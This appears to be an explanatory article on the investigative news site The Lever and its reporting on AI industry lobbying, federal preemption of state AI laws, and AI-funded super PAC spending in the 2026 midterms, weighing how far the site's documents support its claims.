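# The Lever's Reporting on AI Lobbying and Regulation

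## How The Lever began, who pays for it and what it stands for

The Lever is a reader-supported American investigative news site that reports on how corporate money shapes politics. David Sirota, a journalist who had just been a speechwriter for Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign, started it as an email newsletter in April 2020. Its reporters became known for covering banks, railroads and aircraft makers, and the politicians who are supposed to regulate them. They turned to artificial intelligence as AI companies began to lobby in Washington and the state capitals, and later to spend on the 2026 midterm elections. The outlet's distrust of corporate power influences how it interprets those companies' motives.

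### From newsletter to newsroom

Sirota has moved between journalism and politics throughout his career. Tobitt's April 2024 profile in the British trade publication Press Gazette, *The Lever gets reader backing to expose corporate corruption*, lists earlier jobs as a Guardian US columnist and as senior investigations editor at the International Business Times. In 2019 he became a speechwriter and senior adviser to Sanders, the Vermont senator then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. Some critics called him the senator's social media "attack dog", a charge he denied in a 2020 interview with The Independent.

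When the campaign ended, Sirota went back to reporting. That May, the socialist magazine Jacobin (2020) announced that he was joining as an editor at large and that it would support his new newsletter, Too Much Information. He also helped write the story for *Don't Look Up* (2021), a Netflix satire about scientists who warn of a comet and public figures who don't want to listen. The script earned an Oscar nomination.

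The newsletter began in April 2020 and took the name The Daily Poster about six months later, though later accounts, including its own post a year after the launch, usually say The Daily Poster launched that April. In *Our Big Announcement*, Sirota explained the new name and introduced the journalists he had brought on with subscribers' money: Andrew Perez, Julia Rock, Walker Bragman and Matthew Cunningham-Cook. A subscription cost $5 a month. In May 2021 the publication moved from Substack, a newsletter platform, to its own website. It became The Lever in March 2022, when Sirota's post *Introducing The Lever* drew on Archimedes' idea that a strong enough lever can move the world.

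By April 2024 the original team of two had grown to 19, according to Tobitt, with nine new hires announced that month. In May 2025 The Lever's staff page listed 15 people, including four reporters and four podcast producers. In June 2026, Brooker (2026) reported in *How slow journalism is paying off for The Lever under Trump Two* that the staff would reach a record 21 once the outlet filled six vacancies, so it again had 15 people at the time. The Lever also publishes less than it used to. Managing editor Joel Warner told Tobitt in 2024 that the aim was an original, fully reported story every day. Two years later he put the rate at two or three a week and said the bar for a story had risen.

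The Lever employs podcast producers because audio is a large part of its work. Since 2022, Sirota has hosted *Lever Time*, which mixes the newsroom's reporting with interviews. *Master Plan*, a documentary series, covers one subject each season. Its first season, which began in 2024, was about the fifty-year effort to loosen American campaign finance and bribery law.

### Who pays, and who owns it

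Tobitt reports that The Lever had 112,000 subscribers, free and paying combined, in April 2024. Brooker reports more than 260,000 free subscribers in June 2026, up 66% since 2025, which implies roughly 157,000 a year earlier. The two totals are not directly comparable because Brooker's excludes paying subscribers. The Lever does not disclose how many paying subscribers it has, but it does release their growth rate. Their number grew 10% in 2025, compared with 16.5% in an earlier year, which Tobitt gives as 2023 and Brooker as 2024. Whichever year is correct, the free list is growing much faster than the paying one.

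The Lever depends on those paying readers. "We have essentially no other revenue," Warner told Tobitt, though readers had also made 2,200 one-off donations through an online tip jar in 2023 and the site had begun to experiment with advertising. Brooker found a similar mix in 2026, with about 2,000 donations the year before and a "small chunk" of income from ads and sponsorship. The larger change was a paywall. Until 2025, anyone who registered could read everything. Registered readers now get three articles a month, and full access costs $10 a month, though Warner calls the paywall "very porous" and invites people who cannot afford it to write in and ask for access.

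CJR, the Columbia Journalism Review, reported in 2024 that The Lever was funded by subscribers and also by the Jacobin Foundation, the nonprofit behind Jacobin magazine, which syndicates The Lever's coverage. How much the foundation pays is unclear. ProPublica's *Jacobin Foundation Ltd*, a summary of its tax filings, lists total revenue of $4.1 million for 2024 and has no separate line for The Lever. If Warner's "essentially no other revenue" was accurate, the sum was small.

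By its own account, The Lever is a private business that sells subscriptions and also accepts donations. Its staff page gives Sirota's title as "Founder, owner, and editor-in-chief", and its *Lever Actions* page also describes him as the owner. American nonprofits do not have owners. The Lever's appeals for donations make it sound like a nonprofit, and at least one widely used reference entry wrongly lists the site as noncommercial.

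The Jacobin Foundation has to file a public return every year with its revenue and its officers' pay. The Lever, as a private company, does not, so anyone who wants to know where its money comes from has to rely on what its editors tell interviewers. That is a little awkward for an outlet that specializes in investigating other people's money. However, neither Press Gazette nor CJR reported a corporate backer, and dependence on readers does protect the newsroom from the companies it covers. It also exposes the newsroom to pressure from readers. Warner described subscribers who pay because they "really believe in what we're doing", and such readers may be less forgiving of a story that clears a corporation than of one that finds wrongdoing.

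### The mission and the slant

The site's statement of purpose has barely changed since 2022. The Lever presents reader-supported media as "an antidote to corporate media propaganda" and says its kind of journalism "can force politicians and corporations to fulfill their promises." Warner told Tobitt more bluntly that the site's daily business is to show corporate power "making everything worse for the rest of us."

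Sirota does not accept that any of this makes him a liberal journalist. In the 2026 interview *I've lived through the definition of insanity*, he told Schnuer that words like left and right mean very little, that a journalist's job is to hold power accountable, and that in America the people with most of the money hold most of the power. He is open about having a viewpoint, but he distinguishes that from skewed reporting. He says The Lever avoids skewed reporting because nearly everything it publishes rests on documents, which it links so that readers can check them.

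The Lever called its journalism nonpartisan in 2023, which is accurate if the word means being willing to criticize Democrats. When it relaunched its weekly podcast in 2024, it opened with how the Democratic Party machine had blocked primary challenges to Joe Biden. CJR surveyed a group of left-leaning news start-ups and set The Lever apart because it looks mainly at corporations and their executives. CJR found that the others all kept at least an implicit interest in Donald Trump, some much more than others.

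The Lever is not politically neutral in the wider sense of the word. Its staff page recommends the newsletter "so you know where your activism is needed." One of its sign-up pages offers a free series whose title tells Democrats, with a half-masked expletive, not to mess things up, which is advice one gives to one's own side. InfluenceWatch, a conservative-run site that profiles advocacy groups, notes that The Lever's founder, David Sirota, is married to Emily Sirota, a Democratic state representative in Colorado. The marriage is relevant when The Lever writes about state legislatures. In 2023 the media reporter Brian Stelter profiled David Sirota and asked whether he was a journalist or an activist. The summary on Air Mail's *Brian Stelter* page says "The answer is yes," suggesting that he is both.

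"Populist" is probably the most accurate label. The typical Lever story sets the public against a company and the officials who did what it wanted. Sirota's defense of this is good but incomplete. A lobbying report contains the same figures whoever links to it, but a journalist's viewpoint can still affect which reports they choose and how they connect one document to the next.

### A worked example: Silicon Valley Bank

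The Lever usually waits for an event in the news, then searches public records for what the people involved had earlier asked of the government. The best-known example is a story it published on March 10, 2023, the day California regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology start-ups and their investors. It was the second-largest bank failure in American history at the time.

The reporters began with a written statement that the bank's president, Greg Becker, had submitted to a Senate panel in 2015. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had imposed extra supervision, including stress tests and capital requirements, on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Becker's bank was approaching that threshold, and he asked Congress to raise it to $250 billion, citing the "low risk profile of our activities and business model."

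The bank's lobbying disclosures came next. Federal law requires firms and organizations that lobby Congress or federal agencies to file these reports every quarter. They list the money involved, the subjects and usually the particular bills, but not what the lobbyists argued or whether they persuaded anyone. Silicon Valley Bank's reports named a 2015 bill, the forerunner of the law Trump signed in 2018, which raised the threshold to $250 billion. The bank had by then spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying.

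The reporters also looked at campaign money. Seventeen Senate Democrats, including Mark Warner of Virginia, had voted for the 2018 law. Becker had held a fundraiser for Warner at his California home in 2016, and the bank's political action committee had given Warner's campaigns $10,000 over two election cycles. The last document was a press release issued that same Friday by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which took over the bank. It listed the bank's assets as $209 billion at the end of 2022, well below the threshold Becker had asked for.

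This is impressive work for one day, and its main claims hold up. Fortune (2023) reported the same 2015 request and the same change in the threshold, adding that the bank had only just passed $50 billion when the law changed. The Lever got one detail wrong in its first version, which had Becker delivering the statement in person. It corrected this at the foot of the story, in line with its promise in *Ethics and Standards* to acknowledge and correct factual errors quickly.

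The story is weaker where it links the bank's lobbying to the law. The Lever wrote that the bank spent half a million dollars and "lawmakers obliged", and called Becker's effort "ultimately successful". Becker did get what he wanted, but the 2018 law changed the rules for every bank with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets, and one bank's filings can't show how much its lobbying affected the vote.

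The filings also do not establish that tougher supervision would have saved the bank. The Lever quotes people who had warned against loosening supervision, including Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules and told the Federal Reserve in 2019 that its plans "could be disastrous". That forecast was about a whole class of banks and does not establish why this one failed. The same story mentions other possible causes. The bank reportedly had no chief risk officer in the months before the collapse, and more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. The Lever's reporting shows what the bank asked for, what it spent and what Congress did. A causal link between them is plausible, but the documents alone do not prove it.

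### How the stories travel

The Guardian ran the bank story the morning after The Lever published it, as *Silicon Valley Bank chief pressed Congress to weaken risk regulations* (Burns, Sirota and colleagues, 2023), under the names of four Lever reporters. Jacobin ran it as *Silicon Valley Bank's President Pressed Lawmakers for Weaker Banking Regulations* (2023), with an almost identical opening. Truthout and ScheerPost, two left-leaning sites, also republish Lever articles, and Common Dreams' *David Sirota* page collects pieces by the founder. The Lever's newsroom of fifteen reaches its audience largely through other outlets and services. Tobitt reports that its website had almost two million visits in 2023, while its stories had more than 14 million views through services such as Apple News and Google News.

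A Lever investigation republished in Jacobin and ScheerPost is still one piece of reporting, though readers can easily mistake republication for confirmation. The Intercept (2023) cited The Lever for Becker's request in its own story about the bank's lobbyists, two of whom had been senior aides to the House Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. That story added new reporting but still relied on The Lever for the information about Becker.

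According to David Sirota's website, The Lever shared the 2023 Izzy Award for independent media, which honored a series on dark money made with ProPublica, and *Master Plan* won a National Press Club award in 2025.

### Super PACs, dark money and preemption

The committee that gave Mark Warner $10,000 was an ordinary political action committee, or PAC, which may give limited amounts of money directly to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, from companies as well as individuals, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It mostly buys advertising. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, so reporters can usually see who is behind it.

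A dark money group is a nonprofit that spends on politics without having to name its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit but not the donors behind it. Joel Warner told Brooker that The Lever had begun its 2026 midterm investigations early for this reason, hoping to connect dark money groups and shell operations before larger newsrooms got involved.

Federal preemption occurs when a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. It rests on the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Companies that operate nationally often ask for it because following one rule is cheaper than following fifty, and winning once in Congress is easier than winning in every state capital. Congress can bar states from regulating something without replacing their laws with a strong federal rule, or with any federal rule at all.

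## Reporting on AI lobbying and the fight over state AI laws, 2023 to mid-2026

The Lever's founder, Sirota, was writing about the AI industry's political influence well before Congress tried to override state AI laws. His early article *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* appeared in Jacobin in about the spring of 2023, judging by its place in the magazine's listing just above his articles on Silicon Valley Bank and on Justice Clarence Thomas's gifts from a billionaire. He argued that technology companies lobby politicians and have also "infiltrated the academic institutions studying and often promoting AI".

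The comparison is with cigarette makers, who from the 1950s paid for research that prolonged doubt about whether smoking caused cancer. If AI companies fund the people who study AI, lawmakers will struggle to find impartial advice. But funding alone doesn't prove that anyone distorted a finding, and the case against tobacco rested on internal company documents as well as grants. Another complaint in 2023 was that the industry paid too little attention to AI's "potentially catastrophic downsides", but by September 2026 The Lever was arguing that talk of catastrophe served the industry.

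### Washington's attempts to override the states

In May 2025 House Republicans put a state AI law moratorium into President Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The House passed the bill 215 to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A handful of Republicans had objected that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The Markup called it a ten-year ban, but Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) describes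 the version that failed as a five-year ban.

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against state AI laws, according to a Jenner & Block client alert by Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025). A White House framework followed in March 2026. In June, two House members, one from each party, released the draft Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and, in exchange, bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Meanwhile, the states kept legislating, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The dispute was still going on in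 late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on a group that had contested every federal move since the order.

### The landlords' software

Most discussion of the moratorium concerned AI developers, but The Lever found that RealPage, a Texas firm whose software recommends rents to landlords, also stood to gain. The Justice Department had sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that the software let competing landlords share private data and push up rents. RealPage denies wrongdoing. Several cities, including San Francisco and Philadelphia, had banned such software.

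On May 13, 2025, the day a House committee took up the moratorium, Luke Goldstein and Katya Schwenk reported in The Lever that it could wipe out such rules. Jacobin reprinted their story as *Republicans Are Giving Rental Price-Fixing a Green Light* (2025). Their sources, congressional staffers and outside policy advocates, read the provision as covering pricing software.

Other coverage supports that reading. Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported the same effect, and The Real Deal's *GOP Tax Bill Threatens Local Bans on Rent Algorithms* (2025) quotes the president of Providence's city council as saying, "We would no longer be able to enforce this ban." The Lever may have understated the provision's reach. Goldstein and Schwenk described a ban on passing new regulations, but the committee's text barred states from enforcing both new and existing ones.

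The moratorium could have freed RealPage from the local bans. But an analyst at Capstone, a firm that advises investors on policy risk, expected it to have no real impact on the lawsuits against the company, according to Inman's *RealPage May Catch Break Under Trump's "One, Big, Beautiful Bill"* (2025). Those suits rest on existing antitrust and consumer protection law, and Capstone thought the damages could reach $73 billion.

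The evidence on lobbying is thinner. Goldstein and Schwenk found that the National Multifamily Housing Council, a landlords' trade group that represents RealPage, had raised its lobbying spending from $4.8 million to nearly $9 million in five years. RealPage executives had long donated to the council, which disclosed in early 2025 that it was lobbying on AI in rental housing. But lobbying reports give one total for all subjects, so the $9 million also includes the council's lobbying on other issues. RealPage itself spent far less. *RealPage and Its Private Equity Owner Are Spending Big On Lobbying* (2025), published by Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence, reports $130,000 for advice to Congress on "algorithmic pricing issues" by that August. RealPage's owner, the private equity firm Thoma Bravo, had paid two other lobbying firms $420,000.

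Successive accounts reported the trade group's figures less accurately. On May 27, Senator Elizabeth Warren and four colleagues wrote to RealPage's chief executive, citing The Lever repeatedly. Their *Letter to RealPage on AI moratorium* (2025) correctly attributes the rise to the trade group. A press release from Warren's office two days later, *Warren, Senators Press RealPage on Multi-Million Lobbying Campaign* (2025), attributes it to RealPage itself. The property news site Bisnow then went further in *Senate Democrats Demand Answers About RealPage Lobbying Activity*, writing that The Lever had said the trade groups lobbied at RealPage's behest.

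RealPage told Bisnow that it "was not involved in the AI moratorium provision" and that the senators' letter "grossly misstated our lobbying efforts". The letter gave the trade group's numbers correctly, and the complaint would have been fairer if directed at the press release.

### From Congress to the statehouses

Within weeks of the Senate vote, The Lever reported on Colorado, which had passed a broad AI law in 2024. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had vetoed a ban on rent-setting software that spring, called an emergency session in August 2025 to weaken the AI law. In a story that Jacobin reprinted as *Colorado May Bar Consumers From Suing AI Businesses* (2025), The Lever reported that one bill would stop consumers from suing businesses whose AI broke consumer protection rules. Its sponsors presented the bill as requiring AI systems to obey those rules, but experts told The Lever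 that they already had to. Only the attorney general could have sued under the bill, according to Futurism. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, told The Lever this meant "fewer avenues for people to seek justice."

Hours after the story came out, lawmakers amended the bill to protect consumers' right to sue. In its follow-up, which the blog post *The Vampire Loses* (2025) quotes at length, The Lever wrote that lawmakers "abruptly backtracked" after it exposed them. The timing gives The Lever a stronger claim to influence than most news sites have. But the sponsors may never have meant to block lawsuits, and may have just fixed loose wording when someone pointed it out. The Lever also softened its claim between the two stories, first writing that the bill "would prohibit" lawsuits and then that, according to experts, one line "could have prohibited" them.

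The follow-up also named Palantir, a surveillance technology company based in Denver, among the firms the line could have shielded. That alone does not show that Palantir asked for the line. The Lever called the group behind the bill bipartisan, while Futurism identified all four sponsors as Democrats, so Democrats were among The Lever's targets on either account.

Colorado's 2024 AI law did not last. In May 2026 its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told fellow lawmakers that it could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending, as Woodruff (2026) reported in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. Rodriguez is not a neutral witness, since he had just lost, but he had seen the lobbying more closely than any reporter.

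The Lever's strongest documents from this period concern Google. In December 2025, the month of Trump's order, it reported from public records that Google had paid more than $2,000 per lawmaker, as "gifts", to bring state legislators to a three-day summit in Chicago. Jacobin's *Google Paid to Fete Key Lawmakers at a Secret Summit* (2025) describes hotel rooms at up to $500 a night, a party at the Wrigley Field baseball stadium and sessions on the benefits of AI. Dozens of the guests would soon be considering bills on AI, data centers and online privacy. The company, the recipients and the benefit all appear in the records, so readers don't have to infer a connection from a trade group's budget. The records do not show whether the trip changed any votes.

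Calling the summit "secret" is a stretch, however. The Oregon Government Ethics Commission's *Advice No. 25-645I* (2025), dated October 6, replies to a public affairs firm that had asked how the state's gift rules applied to this trip. Google may have kept the public out of the summit, but at least one state's ethics officials knew about it weeks in advance.

### The Searchlight Institute's board

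In April 2026 The Lever reported on the Searchlight Institute, a new Washington think tank that urges Democrats toward the political center and has favored lighter regulation of AI. According to The Lever, its board included Simone Coxe, a philanthropist and prolific Democratic donor whose multibillion-dollar fortune comes largely from her husband's investments in Nvidia. Nvidia designs chips used in AI data centers, so it could gain both from looser rules and from Searchlight's defense of data center construction. Jacobin reprinted the story as *The "Moderate" Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules*.

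The reporting began with Searchlight's incorporation documents in the District of Columbia, which list Coxe as a director. Searchlight had not disclosed the association. A nonprofit files these documents when it is created, long before its first tax return. Because nonprofits can usually keep their donors' names private, the list of directors may be the best early clue to who backs a new one. *Tench Coxe*, a biography on Nvidia's website, confirms that Coxe's husband joined the company's board in 1993.

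The Lever was right to publish this, because anyone weighing Searchlight's advice on AI would want to know it. But it doesn't show that Coxe influenced that advice. A group that exists to pull Democrats toward the center would probably favor lighter rules for business whoever sat on its board, and donors tend to join organizations they already agree with. Showing influence would take other evidence, such as board minutes or a change in Searchlight's position after Coxe arrived. The Lever is fairly careful to say only that Coxe's money "could boost" the industry's efforts, but the reprint's headline, which puts "Moderate" in quotation marks, suggests a firmer conclusion.

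Coxe is also a director of CalMatters, a California news organization that Coxe cofounded. CalMatters includes The Markup, whose stated aim is to challenge technology to serve the public good. CalMatters is an inexact comparison because boards are usually less involved in the work at newsrooms than at think tanks, but it is still a reason not to infer an organization's views from a director's shareholdings.

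### One lobbyist in four

Stories about one landlords' group or one think tank give little sense of how much AI lobbying there is overall. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, used federal disclosures to count lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles. It found 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, according to Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) reported that spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million that year.

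The money works out to about $36,000 per lobbyist. That figure is rough because the two counts differ in scope, but it would not pay for a full-time Washington lobbyist. Many of the 3,570 probably lobbied on AI as one issue among several, and "one in four" makes the effort sound more concentrated than it was.

Spending on AI lobbying was clearly rising. Bloomberg Government found that OpenAI and Anthropic both set new highs in the first quarter of 2026, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes another spike in the third. These totals don't separate lobbying against regulation from lobbying for it. They combine spending by companies that want fewer rules with spending by Anthropic, which partly funds a political group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules.

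The totals also show the scale of The Lever's cases. RealPage's $130,000 is 0.1 percent of Bloomberg Government's figure. A small sum can still matter a great deal if it goes toward one line in one bill, and The Lever is good at finding such lines. But its reporters choose cases because they look bad, so the cases don't show how the typical AI lobbyist behaves.

### Fifty rulebooks

RealPage told Bisnow that it wanted a "consistent regulatory approach to AI, rather than a patchwork of state and local legislation". The argument deserves serious consideration, though it is easy to dismiss coming from a company that faced local bans.

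A developer typically trains a model once and offers it across the country. If California, Texas and New York each set different rules for its design, the developer has to build for the strictest state or maintain several versions, which a start-up can afford less easily than Google can. One state's legislature may also end up setting terms for people in the other forty-nine, who never elected it. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation and interstate commerce* argues for blocking state rules on "the design and performance of AI models". The Washington Examiner reported that states and localities had passed or were considering about 1,000 AI bills.

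That number exaggerates the burden, because many bills never become law. Public Citizen counted at least 200 existing laws that the moratorium would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government. Kak and Myers-West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, say the complaint about a patchwork is "not grounded in fact" because state rules are targeted and easy to administer. Their claim goes too far, because even fifty reasonable laws can conflict with one another.

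The Lever's objection is clearest in its RealPage story, where it called the moratorium a "massive artificial intelligence giveaway" because companies would have shed state rules without taking on federal ones. Rents are a good example for its side because housing is local. A landlord in Providence already has to follow the city's housing code, and a national standard for rent-setting software would save too little to justify ten years without local rules.

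The objection is much weaker against the June 2026 draft. That bill would impose federal duties on large developers, and its bar on state law covers only model development. A city that bans rent-setting software is regulating what landlords do with a product, so its ban would probably survive.

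## Following AI money through the 2026 midterms

Investors who wanted Congress to override state AI laws also spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, the super PAC network they launched in August 2025, favors one national AI standard over state rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the network $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

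Its rival, Public First Action, gets part of its money from Anthropic and backs candidates who favor AI safety rules. Janssen (2026) explained in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* that two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it as a counterweight. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, with names such as Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC, so voters who read the name at the end of an ad learn little about who paid for it.

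### The podcast and the candidate

*Lever Time*, The Lever's podcast, covered the subject in *What Tech Wants*, a series about "why Silicon Valley is buying our democracy". By March 2026 the series had reached its third part, "God In The Machine", in which the producer Ariella Markowitz turned to AI and presented the midterms as the industry's battlefield. The episode's summary contrasts one technology chief executive, who warns that AI could "destroy all life on Earth", with other "industry giants" fighting rules that might limit it. The Lever therefore knew early on that the industry was divided. But the series assumed that the money was buying something, and the election results later made that less certain.

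In April Sirota interviewed Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former Palantir engineer who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The episode, The Lever's *Why Is AI Afraid Of This One Guy?*, introduces Bores as the super PACs' "number-one target" and asks what he did to become one. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, as Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) reported. The act requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and disclose serious cases of misuse, according to CNBC (2026).

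The final law was weaker than the version Bores had backed. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, rewrote the legislature's bill in December 2025, using language that technology companies favored. Some of the same interests had held fundraisers for her in the preceding weeks, according to an American Prospect report that The Nation (2025) quotes. After the changes, Leading the Future supported the law but continued to oppose a lawmaker who had backed the earlier version, according to a CNBC story reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

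That lawmaker was evidently Bores. According to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026), an early ad against him argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". RealPage made the same argument. But a group that objected only to the law could have stopped once it was satisfied with the text. Leading the Future continued, which gave other legislators a reason to hesitate before writing such a bill and may have been intended to do so.

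Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to Stan, and Public First Action spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. On either count, this was by far their biggest fight. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the June primary.

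The result doesn't fit The Lever's picture of one man against the AI industry very well. By the end, AI money for Bores was nearly double the AI money against him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting an obviously friendlier candidate. The spending alone can't explain the loss, because the field was crowded and voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

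### The House Democrats' AI commission

The Lever's most ambitious campaign finance story on AI came out in September. Truthout republished it as *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had just told ABC that a party commission would present "an aggressive framework" for regulating AI. He had set up the five-person commission in December 2025. Its co-chairs are Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, and Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone are members because of other posts they hold.

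Goldstein reviewed campaign finance records and found that the commission was full of Democrats who had received "outsized financial support" that election cycle from super PACs, executives and investors linked to AI. He wrote that the support "seems intended to shape the party's policy response to AI", particularly if Democrats won a majority in November.

Other reporting gives spending figures for two of the co-chairs, Foushee and Gottheimer. Shortly before Foushee's primary on March 3, The American Prospect reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Anthropic-funded network, was spending nearly $700,000 to support her. Federal filings confirmed about $270,000 of that, and unnamed sources told the magazine that another $420,000 was coming. Foushee's campaign did not reply to the magazine's questions. The same PAC had bought $300,000 of ads for Gottheimer.

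Gottheimer seems to have had help from the rival network too. In April, the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) wrote to him and four other House Democrats, urging them to disavow Leading the Future's support.

Goldstein's article says the commission's members "received a bonanza in campaign funding", which is imprecise for super PAC spending. Foushee's campaign never held the $700,000 and had no legal right to direct it. In practice, though, campaigns and super PACs are less separate than this suggests. Foushee's website had a "red box", a public message showing super PACs what a campaign would like them to tell voters, and her campaign revised it during the race.

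### What the filings can and cannot show

Federal filings list the source, size and date of each gift to a super PAC, along with the candidates the PAC spent money to support or oppose. They also list individual donors' employers, so a journalist can identify donors who work for AI companies. This is strong evidence that the companies can't easily dispute.

Deciding what counts as "AI-linked" still requires judgment. Almost every large technology company now sells AI, and a venture capitalist may hold shares in dozens of firms, only a few of which make AI models. A broad definition gives a much larger total than a narrow one. Whether a total is "outsized" also depends on the comparison. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, so she would probably raise a lot from technology workers regardless of what Congress was doing about AI. The fairest comparison would be with other senior Democrats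 from similar districts.

Filings don't record a donor's motive, so Goldstein was right to write "seems intended". The timing gives his interpretation some support. Jeffries named Foushee to the commission in December, and Jobs and Democracy PAC was advertising for her within three months. A company that wanted influence over the Democrats' AI policy would start with the people drafting it. But a company that merely liked Foushee's views would have spent the same money in the same weeks, because that was when she faced a serious challenger.

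It is just as hard to tell whether money changed politicians' positions or rewarded positions they already held. Gottheimer seems more likely to have already held his. On the day Jeffries announced the commission, *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (Shaw and Moore, 2025) reported that Gottheimer owned up to tens of millions of dollars of stock in technology companies that were trying to block state AI laws. That July, he had helped introduce a bill to let financial firms test AI products under looser rules. Lofgren ranked second among current House Democrats in money received from the internet industry over the years.

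By January, advocacy groups were complaining to Jeffries about such ties, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). The ties make the commission look friendlier to the industry, but all this came before the 2026 ads for Foushee and Gottheimer, so it is harder to blame the ads for that.

The co-chairs' later behavior is mixed evidence. On June 4 they refused to support the bipartisan draft bill that would have limited state laws on AI development. Their statement, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." If Leading the Future had backed Gottheimer to win support for such a national standard, it had not succeeded by then. But Public First Action has fought attempts to override state laws, so the refusal fits that network's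 goals well. The refusal could also reflect views the co-chairs already held.

### Money given and money spent

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from tens of millions of dollars to nearly $200 million, mostly because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives the largest total. The center, a nonprofit that wants stricter limits on election money, found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups by late September.

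Much less of this money reached congressional races. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Both figures can be correct, since Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank and had also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First Action on condition that none of it went to elections, according to Sledge. Even with that condition, the gift could free up other money for campaigning.

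The reported totals for Leading the Future alone also differ. In April the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later OpenSecrets, which compiles federal filings, reported that it had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Part of the gap may be money held by affiliates such as Build American AI, a nonprofit that lobbies against state rules and doesn't have to name its donors.

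The Lever's summary of the Bores interview describes a network of super PACs with "more than $100 million in the bank", but that figure was probably too high. About a month earlier, The American Prospect had reported that Leading the Future had raised $125 million and had $70 million left. The Lever may have mistaken the amount raised for the amount on hand, or included other groups' money.

All of these sums leave out a large part of AI money, the donations to the president. In September 2026 a White House lunch on AI with technology executives produced a voluntary safety agreement. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reports Public Citizen's calculation that those executives, their families and their companies had given $227 million to Trump's campaign, super PAC, inauguration and favored projects, including money paid in legal settlements. Elon Musk, who has many interests besides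 AI, accounts for $105 million of that.

### One industry or two

Goldstein's story on the commission attributes its members' funding to "Big Tech". The phrase usually means Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, none of which is the main funder of either network. Meta runs a separate operation, with $65 million for state legislative races. More importantly, the phrase lumps together two groups that had just spent more than $20 million fighting each other over Bores. The best-documented part of the "Big Tech" money for Foushee came from a network that campaigns for stronger safeguards, and whose PAC advertises itself as backing Democrats "who put people before Big Tech." Readers of the story would naturally assume that the money came from opponents of regulation.

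There is a reasonable case for treating the two networks alike. Campaign Legal Center groups OpenAI and Anthropic as "Big AI" because both stand to profit from the rules they are trying to influence. White's tracker, published by Citation Needed, labels Jobs and Democracy PAC a supporter of "pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates". A company that pays for ads supporting its future regulators has a conflict of interest even when it asks for strict rules, since those rules may suit it better than they suit its competitors. The networks' disagreement over preemption is also narrower than their slogans suggest. Carson, who leads the Anthropic-funded side, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington adopted a comprehensive approach.

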